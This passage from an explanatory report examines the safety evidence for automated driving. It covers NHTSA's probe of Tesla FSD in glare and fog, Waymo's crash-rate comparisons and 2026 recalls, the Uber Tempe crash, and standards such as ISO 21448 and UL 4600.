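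Musk's second argument shows that driving by sight can be as safe as human driving, but not that current cameras and networks achieve that safety in glare or fog. Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı* reports Musk's acknowledgement that small, dark animals on grey asphalt are hard to detect at night.

According to NHTSA, Tesla described its "direct photon counting" technique on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the network works from the sensor's raw measurements instead of a picture already processed for human viewing. This could plausibly help in part, because processing can discard brightness differences that the sensor recorded. It couldn't help with saturated pixels or with light that dust or fog had scattered away.

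Outsiders can't check how well it works. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep parts of its presentation on photon counting confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). Another of Tesla's responses that summer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Companies often have legitimate reasons to protect technical details, but until someone publishes test results, the only evidence for the claim about glare is Tesla's own statement.

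Tesla also defends FSD more broadly by citing its crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. These figures measure a driver and FSD together. They also average over all visibility conditions, so FSD could double the overall distance between collisions and still make driving in low sun more dangerous.

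### The July 2026 request

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the car cannot clear, such as airborne obstructions or light sources that prevent it from classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

In Request 4, NHTSA asks for all internal communications, test records and safety assessments connected with "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had given the agency earlier. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of a camera-only design. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, and the title alone is poor evidence that Tesla's engineers knew radar would have prevented crashes.

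Several of the other requests would provide the measurements that this section has found missing:

- Request 7 asks which conditions the system can't recognise. For those it can, it asks how long the system takes to recognise them, alert the driver and disengage.
- Request 8 asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.
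- Request 15 covers two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA wants the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in their training and test data, along with their thresholds and their counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses.
- Request 16 asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes led to more missed detections.

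Request 14 concerns Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. Electrek (2026) describes this as softening the warning. The change may well have made the alert easier to overlook, but if false alarms were common, Tesla could also have been trying to stop drivers from ignoring it. NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the decision, which should help settle the matter if they exist.

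The agency also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla inferred from the many miles its fleet has driven that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". A large fleet meets more rare cases than any single driver, but its mileage alone doesn't show how FSD handled them.

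Tesla's answers to the 24 requests were due on 12 August. A week before the deadline, the company asked for more time on eight of them, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the details of individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. The other 16, including the requests for detection distances and the monitors' error counts, were still due on 12 August.

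The investigation appears to have produced no outcome since then. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to mid-October 2026 and shows neither a recall nor a closure. Tesla has begun to release version 15 of FSD. According to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, the company says this version adapts better to bad weather and a new visual component improves the rate of safety-critical driver interventions 25-fold, but it hasn't explained how it calculated that figure.

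### Relying on the driver

FSD's safeguard works only if a driver is ready to respond to the warning, and Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver at all times. In 2025, Tesla was planning a feature for drivers who seemed drowsy. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, objected in an email to the company that the feature would recommend FSD to drivers who might be unable to supervise it.

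A cabin camera checks whether the driver is watching the road. Digital Trends, citing the owner's manual, notes that this check doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. People put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so the glare that degrades the outward cameras may also make it harder to know whether the driver is watching. Sözcü reports that version 15 extends the check to more situations with hats and sunglasses but makes it less strict in the faster driving profiles.

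### What nine crashes can show

The investigation does not establish that a defect exists. The upgrade could give NHTSA a basis for seeking a recall (Transport Topics, *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'*, 2026), but the agency could also close the case without one. The crashes do show that the degradation detection system can fail in ordinary glare, fog or dust, and that no driver or other safeguard prevented these collisions.

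NHTSA selected the nine cases because a crash had occurred, so they don't show how often the system fails. If the system warned a driver in time and the driver slowed down, there was usually no crash to report. The cases would look much the same whether the system misses one foggy stretch in two or one in ten thousand.

We also can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, because nobody has published how many miles FSD has driven in such conditions. If the total were one million miles, nine crashes would be one per 111,000 miles, nearly five times the US average that Kalra and Paddock used for reported crashes. If it were 100 million miles, the rate would be about a twentieth of that average. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate of human drivers in the same glare and fog.

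Tesla's answers may not fill this gap, because NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, such as FSD or manual driving, but not by visibility.

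## Crash averages of driverless fleets and failures in rare conditions

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage, and its cars have no driver on board to take over, unlike Teslas using Full Self-Driving. Its record therefore shows how often the whole system, including sensors, planning software and remote staff, keeps perception errors from causing harm.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

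By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's Safety Impact page reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The last figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. That count is small, but at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval the reduction would still be about 85%.

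The table gives the numbers of injury crashes for the main types, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
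| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The pedestrian and cyclist rows are the most relevant to perception. If Waymo's detectors often missed people in ordinary city traffic and nothing else compensated, these counts would almost certainly be higher.

Rear-end crashes make up about half of the injury crashes that remain, and other drivers probably cause most of them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless vehicles from several companies between 2021 and 2024. The driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two happen equally often. Jang found no sign in the data that the driverless vehicles provoked these crashes by braking abruptly.

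Waymo built its human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusted the human injury-crash rate upward, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The comparison of crashes with airbag deployment has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction.

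The choice of benchmark affects the results for single cities even more. Waymo's cars had similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human rates are 6.71 and 1.95, so Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix.

Waymo acknowledges that it couldn't match all driving conditions. Its mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages, so it can't adjust for time of day. None of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its fleet hasn't driven far enough. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of driving would result in only about three deaths.

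### What independent researchers found

The most direct check comes from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

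The overall reduction was 68%. It was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. The San Francisco result is much less favourable than Waymo's own. The two studies cover different years and count different crashes, so neither result disproves the other, but a reader who knew only the 90% figure would have too much confidence in it. For injury crashes across all four cities, the institute found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's.

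Jang also points out that more than half of the crashes of driverless vehicles happened with nobody on board, so there was no occupant to injure. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless vehicle and 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only driverless vehicles with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes fell as much as its injury crashes did. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

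Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think Waymo's lower accident rate mostly shows how well automatic braking works. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo in which, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern assistance features. Newer cars therefore account for little of the difference, though the study was partly Waymo's own. The comparison group still included drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

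Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a different criticism in the same article, arguing that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases. He can be right even if every figure is correct.

### The rare-condition record of 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* connects the incident with severe weather in the city. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the interim remedy was to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

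In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. It restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began updating the software on 16 June. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

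The incursions continued after the remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. In a separate incident, police were weaving across all the lanes of a freeway to slow traffic, and a Waymo tried to pass them, briefly using the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes that the police's weaving confused him when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind them. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

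Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide on 18 November, the same day a storm flooded streets in the Bay Area. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, a register entry compiled from press reports, describes one car blocking a flooded intersection in San Francisco and another disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo had followed the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it suspended the service at about 11 a.m. These precautions probably kept many cars out of the water, but not all of them.

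The next day, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which seems to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One is for closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no remedy yet except to stay off freeways. The other is for police hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the 8 May crash that led to it. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo completed an update for the hand-signal problem on 6 November.

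Hardly any of these events appear in the crash comparison, which ends in June, excludes San Antonio and freeways, and counts only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane incidents. The federal crash data that *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* examines include no Phoenix crash connected with freeway construction, even though six cars had driven into construction zones there in April.

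### Perception failures and decision failures

A car can fail in a rare condition because it doesn't recognise what is in front of it, or because it recognises the danger and responds badly. Benchmark accuracy is relevant only to recognition.

The best-documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit her at about 39 mph. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

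| Seconds before impact | Classification | Expected movement, or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unidentified object (lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unidentified object | Moving along the next lane, or not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
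| 1.5 | Unidentified object | Partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; the car warns its operator and starts to slow |

The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 32 metres. The car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking two seconds before the impact.

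Perception failed in part, since the software kept changing its classification of her and never classified her as a pedestrian. But design decisions made that failure much more dangerous. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The developers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. Hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact wouldn't have prevented this collision, but it would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 mph.

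Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while its system was driving and relied on the human operator as the last safeguard, but she was looking at her phone. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. A more accurate classifier might well have saved Herzberg, but so might software that slowed the car for any unidentified object moving towards its lane.

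The San Antonio flood is a clearer case of a bad decision. Waymo's filing with NHTSA records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The recall also describes the defect as a car that may slow but not stop. Perception was probably still incomplete, because a camera or lidar can detect the surface of the water but not easily its depth. But the car had enough information to determine that it might not get through, and more accurate detection would not have helped while its rule was to slow without stopping. That rule suits a shallow puddle but is dangerous in a flood, although stopping on a 40 mph road is also risky because a following driver may not expect it.

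Waymo's other failures are of both kinds. In Phoenix, its cars didn't recognise the closures. For the Bay Area, Waymo blames a failure to recognise the construction zone, a decision to prioritise avoiding other hazards, or both. The car's response to the officer in the May crash was a problem of memory, because it had understood the signal and then acted as though it had lapsed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall, in December 2025, of cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. These cars must have detected the bus, since they stopped for it.

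### The case for judging by the average

The total harm a fleet does is the miles it drives in each condition multiplied by the harm per mile in that condition, summed over all conditions. Someone who wants fewer people hurt should therefore care about this total, however dramatic a single failure looks on video. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The flood, the closed lanes and the hand-signal crash add up to 26 known incidents in 2026. Even if every one of them had injured somebody, they would offset only a small part of that reduction.

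Waymo adds that its average already includes many difficult situations. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week regularly meets pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights, and its crash rate would be higher if its cars couldn't cope with them. The company also cites modelling by RAND, a research organisation, which found that deploying automated cars when they are only somewhat safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

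These are strong arguments against taking the whole fleet off the road, but much weaker ones against restricting it in particular conditions, because a company can keep its cars off freeways and out of storms while still driving on city streets. In November, Waymo stopped its freeway trips and kept the city trips that had produced the good average.

### What the average leaves out

The average depends on where and when the fleet drives. In the storm of 18 November, Waymo withdrew its cars while people went on driving, so the human benchmark includes hours that the fleet avoided. This makes the comparison slightly unfair to human drivers. If 1% of human driving happened in such storms, at three times the usual crash rate, leaving it out would lower the benchmark by about 2%, which can't explain a reduction of 82%. Staying off the road is also a real safety measure, though the passengers may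 then make the same journey in someone else's car. The average is sound for the driving it covers, but it contains almost no information about how a Waymo drives through a flood.

When a fleet expands, the mix of conditions it drives in changes, and a good average can hide the change. Suppose Waymo moves to a city where 5% of driving is on snow. Off snow, its cars still have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers 3.77, but on snow its cars have 10 and human drivers 6. The fleet's overall rate would be 1.14, which is 71% lower than the human rate of 3.88, and the company could truthfully announce that its cars are far safer than human drivers. But it would prevent more injuries by keeping them parked when it snows, and someone would have to measure the rate on snow separately to discover this.

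Defenders of the average can argue that a company expands gradually and will notice when its crash rate rises, but this depends on good data, which outsiders don't have. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. David Harkey, president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but he thinks the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

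A third weakness is that every car in the fleet runs much the same software. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the driver in the next car may read it correctly, but seven Waymos made that mistake on one day in May. Waymo's confidence intervals for its crash rates don't account for such shared errors, because it calculates them with a Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent events. A fleet that causes ten crashes a year in flooded underpasses has the same ten-year average as one that causes none for nine years and then a hundred in a single storm, though after nine years the second fleet's record would show no crashes.

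Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, which no authority can do for human drivers. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood, and it updated every driverless car for construction zones within two weeks in June. But an update may not fix the problem. The closed-lane incidents came back in October, although perhaps from a different cause. The Straits Times reports that most of the school bus violations that led NHTSA to open a new inquiry in November happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

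The average can also miss flaws in new software. Waymo pools the miles from all its past versions, because splitting them by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. The record therefore goes back years, and a flaw introduced last week has not had time to affect it.

An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. People who work in closed freeway lanes rely on the cones to keep traffic out, and 841 fewer injury crashes on city streets don't make those workers safer. California's regulator treated the incursions themselves as the hazard, without waiting for a worker to be hit, though one can argue that every transport policy shifts risks between people and that the total still matters most.

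### What safety standards ask for

Three standards for automated vehicles ask developers to deal with dangerous conditions one by one. They don't set a pass mark for average accuracy.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. Its central idea is the *triggering condition*, a specific condition in a driving situation that sets off a hazardous reaction. Low sun is a triggering condition if it saturates the camera and the detector then misses a pedestrian. Deep water on a fast road is another if the software slows down but keeps driving.

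The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to look for triggering conditions, judge the risk from each, and reduce it by changing the design or by limiting where and when the car may drive. They test the known hazardous situations directly. They have to search for unknown ones, for example by driving on varied roads, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument can still include crash and failure rates.

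UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Koopman led the work on the standard's first draft. The standard lists many hazards and design issues that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It also asks for *safety performance indicators*, measurements chosen to reveal when a claim has become false. For example, if a safety case claims that the cars stay out of closed lanes, each incursion counts against that claim, even if nobody is hurt.

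ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, takes a similar approach to the machine-learned parts of a car. Developers who follow it derive a network's requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle, show that the training and test data cover the conditions in which the car will drive, and keep monitoring the network in use. For any car meant to drive in fog, they would document a test set with 13 foggy images as a gap in coverage.

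None of this guarantees safety. The standards are largely voluntary in the United States, companies usually write their own safety cases, and a careless team can fill in a long list of hazards without thinking hard about any of them. Waymo has a safety case but still had to recall its fleet over problems with floods, cones and hand signals. The company decides whether its cars are safe enough to deploy based on its safety case and tests of each new software version, and uses its crash record only as a check afterwards.
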